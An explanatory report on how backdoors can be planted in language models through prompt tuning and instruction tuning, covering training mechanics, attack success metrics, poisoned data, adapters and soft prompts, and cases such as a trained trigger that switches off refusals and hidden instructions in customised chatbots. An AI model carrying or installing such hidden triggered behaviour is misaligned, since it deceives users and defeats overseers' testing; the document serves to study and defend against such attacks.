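# Backdoors introduced through prompt tuning and instruction tuning of language models

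## How a language model is built and what a backdoor in it is

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that an attacker has trained into the model and that appears only when the input has a certain feature, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model answers normally. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a topic, a style of writing or the length of the input. The behaviour it produces is called the target behaviour. For example, the model might label a spam message as safe or help with a request that it would normally refuse.

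Prompt tuning and instruction tuning are two ways of adapting a language model, and an attacker can use either to install a backdoor. Prompt tuning leaves the model unchanged and trains a short block of numerical vectors that a program places before the user's text. Instruction tuning changes the model by training it on many instructions paired with the answers its developers want. Both use the same procedure that trains the rest of a language model.

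### Tokens, weights and the training loss

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Most English tokens are whole words, but the twelve-word German title of a paper by Einstein splits into 27 tokens. The model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the textbook's illustration, the token after "So long and thanks for" has a 0.44 probability of being "all" and a 0.33 probability of being "the". To write text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

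The model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents the token's meaning. Tokens with similar meanings tend to have vectors that are close together. A large network of simple computing units then multiplies and adds these numbers, layer after layer. The numbers it multiplies them by are its weights, which make up nearly all of its parameters, the values set during training. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. The network can process any vector of the right length, even one that isn't the embedding of a real token, and prompt tuning depends on this.

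Training starts from text in which the next token is already known. At each position t the model sees the true tokens so far, w₁ to wₜ, and assigns a probability to the token that really follows. Jurafsky and Martin write the loss at that position as the negative logarithm of this probability:

Lₜ = −log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ)

If the true next token is "all" and the model gave it 0.44, the loss is 0.82 (in natural logarithms). Had the model given it 0.08, the loss would be 2.53, and at a probability of 1 it would be zero. The training program averages the loss over a batch of text. It then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower that average and how steeply, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

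θ ← θ − η∇L

Here θ is the set of all the weights, ∇L is the list of slopes, and η is the step size. This method is called gradient descent. One step makes the true continuation slightly more probable, and a training run takes a great many steps.

The formula does not measure whether the text is true, harmless or wanted, so a poisoned example, which somebody has made or altered to teach a backdoor, changes the weights in the same way as a clean one. The probability of a continuation also depends on all the text before it, so training can make a continuation likely after one kind of context and leave it unlikely after all others. Useful models rely on this to answer a French question in French and an English one in English. A backdoor is the same kind of link between a context and a continuation, chosen by somebody for a bad purpose.

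A user's prompt changes the context and the intermediate values that the network computes from it, but not the weights, so using a model does not train it.

### The order of construction

Jurafsky and Martin divide the training of a modern language model into four stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has not been trained as an assistant. In instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, the base model trains on instructions paired with responses and learns to answer questions, translate, write code and so on. In preference training, each instruction comes with two responses, and a person or another model has chosen one and rejected the other. The model learns to produce the chosen kind. Finally, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards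 trains the model on multi-step problems with a clear right answer, such as those in mathematics, and reinforces correct results. This list of stages is a convention that changes. Jurafsky and Martin's chapter dated January 2026 has only the first three, and they had added the fourth by August.

Commercial laboratories seldom publish the details of how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI released every stage of a model family along with the data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 processors, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million. Pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens took about 44 of those days. "Midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected material and an extension that let the model handle long documents together took another two or three days. The team spent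 the last nine days on instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, running each stage several times to find good settings.

In practice, training stages can overlap or be skipped. The Olmo team built one variant by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without instruction tuning. They also mixed instruction data into midtraining to prepare the model for later stages, so someone who checks only the dataset labeled "instruction tuning" may miss some of the instructions that a model learned from.

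A later user may then adapt the model. Fine-tuning means further training of a pretrained model, or of a small part attached to it, on a smaller and more specific dataset. Instruction tuning is one type of fine-tuning. A company might fine-tune a finished model to translate, to answer customers in a certain tone or to find faults in its own old code. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, put the typical time for adapting a model to a new task at minutes to hours, whereas pretraining a large commercial model may take months. Many people who could never pretrain a model can therefore adapt one. They often save further effort by training only a small file of extra parameters, called an adapter. LoRA is the best-known type of adapter.

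Prompt tuning belongs to this optional adaptation. It is not a standard step in making a general chat model, and neither the textbook's four stages nor the Olmo pipeline includes it. People typically use it to make a finished model do one job well, such as sorting complaints by department, while keeping the model frozen (with all its weights fixed). The result is a soft prompt, a block of trained vectors for that job. A backdoor in a soft prompt therefore affects those who load that soft prompt. If the backdoor comes from instruction tuning, it is in the model's weights, and everyone who uses or builds on the model inherits it unless something later removes it.

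### Two conditions and three measures

A model has a backdoor if it shows the target behaviour when the trigger is present and behaves normally otherwise. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), defines trigger-based attacks in nearly the same way. It treats a trigger as a type of conditional pattern because researchers have gone beyond single odd words and used long text templates, themes, cues that carry over from one language to another, and vectors that correspond to no text.

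*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) uses one measure for each condition and a third for how exact the trigger is. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour. Clean accuracy is how well the model performs on inputs without the trigger. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model still behaves normally. One of the backdoors in the paper's experiments made a model switch from English to German, which is harmless and easy to count.

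Suppose someone has trained a model to answer English questions in German whenever a certain made-up word appears. A tester who knows the word asks the model 1,000 English questions three times, once unchanged, once with the word added, and once with the word added but one letter of it changed. The tester does the same with a copy of the model that nobody has tampered with.

| Version of the 1,000 questions | German answers, tampered model | German answers, untampered copy |
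|---|---|---|
| No added word | 4 | 3 |
| Trigger word added | 940 | 5 |
| One letter of the word changed | 150 | 5 |

The attack success rate is 940 out of 1,000, or 94%. Clean accuracy is 996 out of 1,000, or 99.6%. The untampered copy scores no higher than 99.7%, so the four German answers are not a sign of damage. Near-trigger accuracy is 850 out of 1,000, or 85%, which means about one near miss in seven activates the backdoor. The model has learned to respond to a slightly wider range of inputs than the exact trigger word.

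An attacker wants all three figures to be high, and no single one is enough to judge a backdoor. A model that answered everything in German would have an attack success rate of 100% but a clean accuracy of zero, and its owner would quickly notice that it was broken. A model that switched to German at any unfamiliar word could have high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate, but its near-trigger accuracy would be close to zero. It would have a backdoor, but a user with an unusual surname might trigger it by accident. Ordinary tests tend to miss a backdoor because a tester who doesn't know the trigger word can measure only clean accuracy, the top row of the table, where the tampered model and the clean copy look the same.

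Experiments define clean accuracy and attack success rate slightly differently, so a reader who compares percentages has to check which definitions are in use. In the language-switch test of Souly and colleagues, clean accuracy is the share of untriggered outputs that stay in the right language. It does not measure the quality of the answers, and for their attacks on fine-tuning the team ran separate benchmarks of general ability. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, study models that sort texts into classes, and their clean accuracy is the share of correct labels. Their attack success rate leaves out every test item whose true label is already the one the attacker wants, so that correct answers are not counted as successful attacks. If a test set has 1,000 film reviews, half of them positive, and the attacker wants the answer "positive",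 a perfect classifier that ignores the trigger would label 500 of them positive. The attack success rate would be 50% if all the reviews counted, but it is zero on the 500 negative reviews alone.

### Cases that test the definition

The two conditions describe only what a model does, so some things that are not backdoors in the usual sense also satisfy them. One example is a jailbreak, a wording that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. If a user finds one months after release, the model misbehaves with that wording and behaves normally without it, so both conditions hold. But a backdoor has to be a trained behaviour, and nobody trained this link into the model; the user found a gap that training had left. Li and colleagues leave such attacks out of their survey on similar grounds, since the attacks work through the input alone and update no parameters.

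A backdoor can look the same as a jailbreak to a user. In another of their experiments, Souly and colleagues trained a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. A user who stumbled on this backdoor's trigger would see what a jailbreaker sees, a string of text that switches refusals off. To tell the two apart, one has to know something about how the model was made.

Prompt injection is not counted as a backdoor either. An attacker plants an instruction in a web page or document that the model later reads and follows, and the effect ends when the text is removed. The survey excludes attacks through prompts, retrieved content and examples in the prompt, though researchers disagree about whether the last kind are backdoors. Zhao and colleagues placed a few correctly labeled worked examples containing a trigger before the user's question, and the models picked up the pattern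 without any training. The average attack success rate was 95% on the OPT family of open models. The paper presents this as a backdoor attack, and it qualifies as one if only the two conditions are applied.

Customised chatbots are harder to fit to the definition of a backdoor. Services such as OpenAI's GPTs let anyone build a special-purpose assistant by writing plain-language instructions that its users cannot see. *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that adds a sentence to these instructions, telling the model to give a certain answer whenever the input has a certain word, sentence structure or topic. The attack does not change the underlying model's weights. With a trigger word, it worked every time on a set of text messages for all six models in the study, and ordinary accuracy stayed comparable to that of a chatbot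 with honest instructions. For the person using the chatbot, the attack seems to meet every part of the definition, including the presence of an attacker, except that it involves no training. The malicious rule is a readable sentence in the instructions, so the company that hosts the chatbot can find and delete it.

Prompt tuning shows that a backdoor need not be in the model's weights. A soft prompt, like a written instruction, sits in front of the user's text and leaves the model's weights unchanged. But gradient descent produces the soft prompt, its vectors need not correspond to any words, and nobody can find a malicious rule in it by reading. A sensible test for distinguishing a backdoor from a written instruction is therefore whether training put the behaviour there, in whatever set of numbers it adjusted. Li and colleagues draw a compatible boundary in their survey, which counts adapters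 and prefix tuning (a close relative of prompt tuning) as fine-tuning, along with changes to the whole model.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety in general. The survey's term for this is safety alignment drift, a marked departure from the model's original safety policy that needs no explicit trigger. The model may refuse fewer harmful requests than before, or it may start to refuse innocent ones. Drift can happen unintentionally. In the survey's experiments, entirely benign training examples were enough to damage the safety of instruction-tuned models. Drift doesn't meet the second condition for a backdoor, because the model no longer behaves normally when the trigger is absent. This also makes drift much easier to detect, since a tester can repeat the safety tests from before the fine-tuning and compare the results.

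One training run can produce both drift and a backdoor. Imagine a model that refused 95 of 100 harmful requests before fine-tuning. Afterwards it refuses 60 of the same requests, but only 5 when a certain phrase is added to the end. The fall from 95 to 60 is drift, and the trigger phrase causes the further fall to 5. Reporting only the last figure, as an attack success rate of 95%, would wrongly attribute the drift to the trigger as well. An experiment on backdoors should therefore also report how the model behaves on the same requests without the trigger, and preferably how it behaved before fine-tuning.

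The last case has a trained behaviour, a trigger and normal behaviour without the trigger, but no attacker. In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained four open models to respond to special markers for purposes that a developer might openly want: stricter refusals, a fixed style, answers reserved for users with the right credential, and a signature that identifies whose model it is. In their formula, the model responds to an input x with the useful behaviour U(x) if the trigger is present and with its ordinary output f(x) if it is not. The same formula describes an attack if U is an attacker's target behaviour. The paper concludes that intent and governance decide whether such a mechanism is a threat or a safety feature.

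That seems right as a definition, and it is why the definition mentions an attacker. In practice, much depends on what "openly" means. The paper describes beneficial triggers as typically transparent, but its identifying signature relies on a secret trigger, and it lists stealth and resistance to tampering among the method's merits. A buyer who has not been told about the signature cannot distinguish it from a secret flaw. A tool that detects conditional behaviour in a model cannot determine who put it there or why.

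### The argument in four premises

The claim that prompt tuning and instruction tuning are open to backdoors is really an argument with several parts, and it is only as good as the weakest of them:

1. Outsiders can influence these stages.
2. The stages can tie a behaviour to a trigger without visible damage to the model's other work.
3. A small number of poisoned examples is enough.
4. Tests and later training do not reliably find or remove the result.

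If outsiders cannot tamper with a model, only dishonest insiders pose a threat. Li and colleagues list four ways outsiders could do it: adding examples to the training data (the route research most commonly assumes), editing the model's weights directly, publishing a poisoned adapter for others to download, and sending data to a company's fine-tuning service. These routes are not necessarily easy to use. Souly and colleagues note that fine-tuning data often come from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but acknowledge that how practical this would be is less well studied.

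The three measures address the premise about visible damage, which requires both a high attack success rate and high clean accuracy. How much the number of poisoned examples matters depends on how the attacker gets in. Someone who slips texts into a shared dataset controls a tiny part of it, so the difference between a few hundred examples and a few per cent of the data may decide whether the attack is possible. Someone who trains and publishes a soft prompt or an adapter chooses all the training examples and could poison half of them with no extra effort.

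Backdoors would be only a nuisance if a careful buyer could remove them with further training. Souly and colleagues describe earlier findings on whether backdoors survive later safety training as inconclusive, and their own experiments did not test it. The answer may also differ between instruction tuning and prompt tuning. An instruction-tuned model usually goes on to preference training and reinforcement learning, either of which might weaken a backdoor, but a soft prompt can reach its user as a finished file that gets no further training.

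## How prompt tuning works

Prompt tuning puts trained vectors, rather than words, in front of a user's text. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, presented the method as a less restricted version of the written prompt. A written prompt can only use words from the model's vocabulary, each of which has a fixed vector, while the vectors in prompt tuning can take any values.

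### The objective and one update

Suppose an input x has n tokens and each embedding vector has d numbers, which is the model's width. Embedding the input gives E(x), a table with n rows and d columns. The soft prompt P is a second table with k rows and d columns. The program stacks P on top of E(x) to make [P; E(x)], which has k + n rows, and the model processes all of them as if they had come from real tokens. If y is the desired answer, the loss for one example is

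L(P) = −log p(y | [P; E(x)])

and training looks for the P that makes the average loss over the dataset as small as possible. This is the ordinary training loss, added up over the tokens of the answer, but the weights θ are now constants and only P changes.

Take a soft prompt of 20 vectors that should make a model sort complaints by department. The vectors need starting values, which can be random numbers, the embeddings of common words or the embeddings of the possible answers. Each update then follows the steps that Lester and Constant (2022), in *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts*, describe:

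1. The program embeds a complaint and puts the 20 vectors in front of it.
2. The frozen model computes a probability for the right answer, say "billing", and the program computes the loss.
3. The program works backwards through the network to find the slope of the loss for each number in P.
4. It changes those numbers, P ← P − η ∂L/∂P, and leaves θ alone.

It may seem odd that a frozen model can pass a training signal back to its input. But freezing only means that the program doesn't update the weights. It can still calculate with them. If h₀ = [P; E(x)] is the input to the first layer and h₁ to h_N are the outputs of the N layers, the chain rule gives

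∂L/∂h₀ = ∂L/∂h_N · ∂h_N/∂h_{N−1} · … · ∂h₁/∂h₀

The weights determine every factor in this product, but they don't have to change. The first k rows of the result are the gradient for P. The program ignores the other n rows, which correspond to the user's words.

A toy model with one weight illustrates this numerically. Suppose the soft prompt is a single number p, the frozen weight is 2, and the input contributes −1. The score is then s = 2p − 1, and the probability of the right answer is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). At p = 0, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. The slope of the loss with respect to s is −0.73, and since s rises by 2 for every unit of p, the slope with respect to p is −1.46. A gradient step with learning rate η = 0.3 moves p to 0.44, which raises the probability to 0.47 and lowers the loss to 0.76. The size of the step depends on the weight, but the step changes only p, so the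 weight remains 2.

A soft prompt can be slow to train despite its small size, because the training signal has to travel through the whole network. *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories* (2026) compares soft prompts of about 80,000 parameters with LoRA adapters of about 40 million. On a Llama model, each training step took 140 seconds with soft prompts and 70 with LoRA. On a Qwen model, it took 48 seconds with soft prompts and 91 with LoRA. Training a soft prompt this way also requires access to the model's weights or to a service that computes gradients, so someone who can only chat with the model can't do it.

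The trained vectors are the same for every input, but their effect varies because the model's layers combine information from the soft prompt with information from the words of the input. This allows a soft prompt without a backdoor to send one complaint to billing and another to repairs. It would also allow a backdoored soft prompt to make the model treat inputs with a trigger differently.

### How small a soft prompt is

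A soft prompt of 20 vectors, each with 4,096 numbers, contains 81,920 numbers in total. Llama-3-8B-Instruct uses vectors of this width, and *PEFT-Bench* (Belanec, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) used that model to compare seven parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods. The model has 8,030,261,248 parameters, so the soft prompt is about 0.001% of its size. At 16 bits per number, the soft prompt takes up 160 KB and the model about 16 GB. The LoRA adapter in the same benchmark has 14,680,064 numbers, which would take up about 29 MB at the same precision.

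Prompt tuning saves storage but adds computation, because the 20 vectors occupy 20 positions in the model's input on every request. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to these methods, describes this extra computation as their main drawback.

### Methods with similar names

Several other techniques put "prompt" in their names or do a similar job, and they differ in which numbers training changes.

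| Method | What somebody chooses or trains | Model's own weights |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | Words, chosen by a person | Unchanged |
| AutoPrompt | Words, chosen by a search program | Unchanged |
| Prompt tuning | Vectors in front of the embedded input | Unchanged |
| Prefix tuning, P-tuning v2 | Vectors at every layer | Unchanged |
| LoRA | Small matrices that the program adds to the weights | Unchanged until someone merges the adapter |
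| Prompt-based fine-tuning | The weights, on inputs in a written template | Changed |

AutoPrompt uses training data to search for the prompt words that work best, which are real words but often make little sense together. Prefix tuning adds trained vectors to the attention calculation, which combines information from different positions, at every layer. P-tuning v2 does much the same, and *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025) describes it as a deep version of prompt tuning. Both of these layer-by-layer methods have more trained parameters than a soft prompt of the same length, and they act on the model at more points.

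LoRA changes the model's weights rather than its input. For a weight matrix W, it trains two smaller matrices, B and A, and the model computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at a typical rank of 16 have 131,072 in total. One pair is larger than the 20-vector soft prompt, and an adapter contains many pairs. LoRA can also directly change parts of the network that soft prompts influence only indirectly. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes that prompt tuning and prefix tuning don't directly adapt the feed-forward layers, where many researchers suspect that models store facts.

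Prompt-based fine-tuning is the easiest method to confuse with prompt tuning. For example, a developer puts each film review into a template such as "[review] The movie is ___", so that the model only has to fill in the blank, and then trains the model's weights, rather than the prompt, on these examples.

Papers about "prompt" backdoors mix these methods. *PoisonPrompt* (Yao, Lou and Qin, 2023) freezes the model but reports AutoPrompt, "Prompt-Tuning" and P-tuning v2 side by side as prompts. For "Prompt-Tuning" it cites the paper on the original P-tuning, a related method that spreads trained vectors through the input, and *PoisonPrompt*'s own formula puts the vectors after the user's text. *BadPrompt* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on "continuous prompts", but the parameters in its training objective include the language model's weights as well as the prompt's. The attacker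 is a service that gives the victim a whole trained model. Such an attack may work without showing that a prompt of 81,920 numbers in front of a frozen model can hold a backdoor. Readers therefore need to check what each experiment trained and which file the victim would receive.

### The scaling result of 2021

Lester and colleagues tested whether a soft prompt could do as well as what was then the usual way to adapt a model, training all its weights once for each task. They tested Google's T5 models in five sizes, up to 11 billion parameters, on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks such as answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. For each task they trained a separate soft prompt, normally of 100 vectors, for 30,000 steps. They compared the results with full training of the same models, and ran each method three times.

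Full training clearly outperformed prompt tuning on the smaller models. The gap narrowed as the models grew, and at 11 billion parameters the two methods performed equally well, although the soft prompt had over 20,000 times fewer task-specific parameters. Most model sizes did much better with 20 prompt vectors than with one, and more than 20 added little, but the largest model gave strong results with a single vector. Lester and Constant attribute this to larger models needing less steering to do a particular task.

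The result is limited because the tasks mostly have short answers, often just a label, so they are a weak test of whether a soft prompt can teach a model to write differently. The team also picked the best version of each prompt using the same development data on which it reported scores, which probably raised the scores a little. The T5 models had been pretrained to fill gaps in damaged text, so the team first trained them for up to 100,000 more steps to continue ordinary text. Without this extra training, some middle-sized models never produced a valid label on many of the tasks and scored zero. This problem matters less for today's chat models, which are trained to continue text from the start.

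### Prompt tuning against LoRA

The 2021 paper could not include LoRA, which appeared a few months later. Recent comparisons mostly favour LoRA, but the largest gap is partly an artefact. Belanec and colleagues tested both methods on 27 datasets and report an average score of 50.0 for prompt tuning and 80.1 for LoRA. Without tuning, the model averages about 57 on the same datasets, so prompt tuning apparently made it worse. On a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, the model scored 0.5 before tuning, 0.7 with a soft prompt and 88.2 with LoRA, so prompt tuning seems to have hardly learned at all.

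The learning rate, η in the update formula, is the likely reason for prompt tuning's poor result in the benchmark. Belanec and colleagues used 0.00005 for every method. Lester and colleagues used 0.3 for soft prompts, but with a different optimiser (the program that turns slopes into steps), so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) used the same type of optimiser as Belanec and colleagues, with learning rates of 0.01 for soft prompts and 0.00001 for LoRA. By that standard, the benchmark's rate was reasonable for LoRA but 200 times too low for prompt tuning. Belanec and colleagues say that soft prompts would probably need separate settings for each dataset. Their result is fair evidence that prompt tuning works badly without such adjustment, but a poor measure of how well it can work.

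*LoRA-PAR* (2025) reports a smaller gap for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on school mathematics problems. The model solved 13.3% of them before training, 26.3% with prompt tuning, 30.0% with prefix tuning and 31.9% with LoRA. The paper promotes a variant of LoRA, and *Beyond LoRA* (2026), a Hugging Face post, warns that researchers may spend less time tuning competing methods than their own.

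Papers that promote soft prompts report that they outperform LoRA. In *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026), small Llama models imitated a safer system better with a soft prompt of 100 trained vectors than with LoRA at each of seven learning rates, sometimes by more than 20%. But the test limited LoRA to the same number of parameters as the soft prompt, far fewer than usual. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports scores of 14.7 for soft prompts and 14.2 for the best LoRA on finding objects in images from a few examples. However, it used the test data to choose the soft prompt's position, so the half-point lead is weak evidence that soft prompts are better.

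*Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) suggests an explanation that fits most of these results. LoRA may do better when a task requires knowledge the model lacks, such as specialised mathematics, while prompt tuning can be the better choice when the model can already partly do the task and only needs the right cue. If so, prompt tuning could still be effective for planting backdoors even though LoRA generally performs better, because the target behaviours in backdoor experiments, such as giving a wrong label or switching to German, are usually things the model can already do.

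### How widely people use it

Few people use prompt tuning now. Hugging Face sampled 20,834 descriptions of shared models that named exactly one parameter-efficient training method, and 20,509 of them (98.4%) named LoRA. The other 325 were split among prompt tuning and dozens of other methods. The sample leaves out public models whose descriptions don't name a method, as well as soft prompts that companies keep private. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls LoRA the standard and prompt tuning "niche".

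Software support for soft prompts has declined as users have moved away from them. An older version of vLLM, a popular program for running models, could load trained prompts from Hugging Face's site. vLLM has since deprecated the feature, according to *Feature Support*, a page for vLLM Ascend, which runs on other hardware. Hugging Face's post says that vLLM now loads only LoRA files. A determined developer can still give vLLM vectors in place of tokens. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* did so, and found soft prompts the hardest of its three methods to train and evaluate because different models needed different workarounds. Researchers still use soft prompts, but a backdoor in one would threaten far fewer systems today than a backdoor in a LoRA adapter.

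### What matters for security

Since people can't read a soft prompt, Lester and colleagues looked up the vocabulary words whose embeddings were closest to each trained vector. The nearest words often had similar meanings, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", and the task's labels were among them too. Read in sequence, the words made little sense. The method also wouldn't expose an attacker whose target was one of the ordinary labels, because those labels show up in clean soft prompts as well. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) trains a separate language model to turn the vectors into a written prompt. That text is still a guess, and a translator trained on clean prompts may well describe the main task and miss a rare exception to it.

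A soft prompt is also easy to share. The 20-vector example would fit in an email, and Lester and Constant trained prompts with as few as 512 numbers. They recommend the small size because it lets one copy of a model serve many tasks at once, with a different soft prompt attached to each request. But each soft prompt works only with the model it was trained for, since the same vectors would have different meanings in another model. Strangers can also share these small files easily, so an attacker could use them to introduce a backdoor.

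Prompt tuning does not change a model's weights, so a company that compares its copy of the model with the publisher's will find the two identical, and scanning the weights will not reveal a backdoor in the soft prompt. The backdoor is easy to remove once someone suspects the soft prompt, because deleting the prompt restores the original model.

Lester and colleagues argue that freezing the weights limits a model's ability to memorise particular words and accidental patterns in the training data. As evidence, they trained on one set of questions and tested on six others from different sources. Soft prompts beat full training on four of the six, by 12.5 points on one and by about a point or less on the other three. Freezing the weights might also make a backdoor harder to install, since a trigger word is a pattern of this kind, but these tests concern patterns that got into the data by accident.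 An attacker puts the trigger and the target answer together on purpose in every poisoned example, so learning the connection lowers the training loss.

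## How instruction tuning works

Instruction tuning trains a model on instructions paired with answers. While a soft prompt prepares a model for one task, an instruction-tuned model should do whatever task the user describes, including tasks that weren't in its training data.

### One record and its loss

A record has up to four parts. This one belongs to an imaginary furniture shop:

| Part | Text | Counts in the loss |
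|---|---|---|
| System message | You help the customer service team of a furniture shop. | No |
| Instruction | Name the department that should deal with this complaint. | No |
| Input (optional) | The shop charged me twice for the same lamp. | No |
| Answer | Billing department | Yes |

Many records have no separate input because the instruction is complete in itself, such as "Name three rivers in France".

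A model processes a single sequence of tokens, so a program has to join the parts of a conversation. The program follows a fixed format, called the chat template, which adds special tokens to mark where each part begins and whose role it belongs to. In the Llama 3.1 template, a header containing the word "assistant" comes before every answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains that training software can search for this header to find where the answer starts. Models that use tools need a richer format. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues put descriptions of the available tools in the system message, gave tool results their own role and added special tokens around the model's tool calls. Once the model is in use, a program formats each user's message with the same template and adds the assistant's header at the end, so that the most likely continuation is an answer.

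Let w₁ to w_T be the tokens of the whole formatted record, and let mₜ be 1 if token t belongs to the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The loss for the record is

L(θ) = −(1/M) Σₜ mₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁; θ)

where M is the number of answer tokens. This is the pretraining loss without the prompt's terms.

Suppose the answer takes three tokens: "Billing", "department" and a marker that ends the answer. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the tokens' losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the mean is about 0.77. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.1, so the model would currently write exactly this answer one time in ten.

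Training then changes the weights so that all three tokens become more probable. The network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability p, the slope of its loss with respect to its score is p − 1, which here gives −0.5, −0.75 and −0.2. Gradient descent therefore pushes hardest to raise the score of "department", the least probable of the three, and pushes down the scores of competing tokens. If one update raised the probabilities to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.85, the mean loss would fall to 0.53. Training can change every weight in the model, unless the developer has chosen to train an adapter instead.

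The most common choice is to count only the answer, according to *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025). *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) does this for an Olmo 3 model and, where the model writes out its reasoning first, counts the reasoning as part of the answer. Developers want a model that answers users' questions and have little use for one that predicts them. If the furniture shop's formatted prompt had 40 tokens and all tokens counted equally, the answer would supply only 3 of the 43 terms, or 7%.

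Some researchers give the prompt tokens a small weight in the loss, or the same weight as the answer, which makes instruction tuning a continuation of pretraining. *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) compares the usual loss, which counts only the answer tokens, with the equal-weight version on the same Llama model and the same 30,000 examples. The average score was 38.7 with the usual loss and 39.4 with equal weights. The gap is small and comes from a single comparison, but it suggests the usual choice is not always best.

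The prompt still affects what the model learns when the mask sets the loss on its tokens to zero. The model computes the answer's probabilities from the prompt, so backpropagation passes through the calculations on the prompt's tokens and changes the weights used there. The model thus learns which features of a prompt should change the answer. A trigger in the prompt can therefore affect training even though the loss does not measure how well the model predicts the trigger.

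### FLAN and tasks that a model has not seen

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) were the first to show clearly, in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, that instruction tuning helps with unfamiliar tasks. They started with a Google base model of 137 billion parameters and 62 public datasets, which they sorted into 12 groups by type of task, such as translation or sentiment analysis. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates that turned its examples into instructions. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging one. They called the tuned model FLAN. The tuning took about 60 hours on 128 processor cores and used less than 2% as many training steps as pretraining.

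To test whether the model had learned to follow instructions in general, the team held out whole groups of tasks and trained a separate model for each held-out group. For entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), they trained a model on the other groups and tested it only on entailment. They also left the paraphrase datasets out of training because they are too similar to entailment.

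On one set of entailment problems, where guessing would score 33.3, the untuned model scored 39.6 and FLAN scored 47.7. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, the score rose from 41.8 to 77.4. FLAN also beat GPT-3, a larger OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, on 20 of 25 datasets without worked examples in either model's prompt. That count slightly favours FLAN because it uses the template that did best on each dataset's development data.

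Training on many tasks might have produced these gains without instructions, so the team also trained versions of the model with less information about the task. The averages below cover four held-out groups.

| Description of the task in training | Description of the task in the test | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Written instruction | 55.2 |
| Name of the task and dataset | Name of the task and dataset | 47.0 |
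| Name of the task and dataset | Written instruction | 46.6 |
| None | Written instruction | 37.3 |

The gap between 55.2 and 37.3 overstates the value of instructions, because the version in the last row was tested on a kind of input it had not been trained on. The second row is a fairer comparison, because that version was trained and tested on the same format, and it still scored 8 points lower than FLAN.

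Variety of tasks mattered more than variety of wording. Performance on held-out groups of tasks generally improved as Wei and colleagues added more groups to the training data, and it had not levelled off at seven. Writing more templates for each dataset made almost no difference. However, FLAN beat the untuned model on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronoun interpretation. Many of these tests ask the model to finish a sentence, which a base model can do without instructions.

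Model size mattered too. Tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse on held-out tasks, perhaps because learning the training tasks used up their capacity. Wei and colleagues mention a similar experiment in which an 11-billion-parameter model improved, and 7-billion-parameter assistants are now common, so the limit is not fixed.

The paper also reports how instruction tuning affects prompt tuning. The team trained soft prompts of ten vectors for eight language tasks, on both FLAN and the untuned model. With only 32 training examples per task, the average score was about 78 on FLAN and 64 on the untuned model. With the full datasets, the averages were 87 and 79. Instruction tuning had made the model easier to steer with vectors as well as with words, which fits the idea that a soft prompt works best when the model can already partly do the task.

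### InstructGPT and the step to assistants

FLAN's training tasks came from academic tests, which most people don't use a chatbot to solve. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) looked at what OpenAI's customers asked GPT-3-based models to do. About 46% of the requests were for new text, such as a story, and only 3.5% were for sorting something into classes.

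OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three steps. First, contractors wrote example answers to instructions, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts paired with such answers. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the first model to produce answers that the second one rated highly. Only the first step is instruction tuning in the sense used here.

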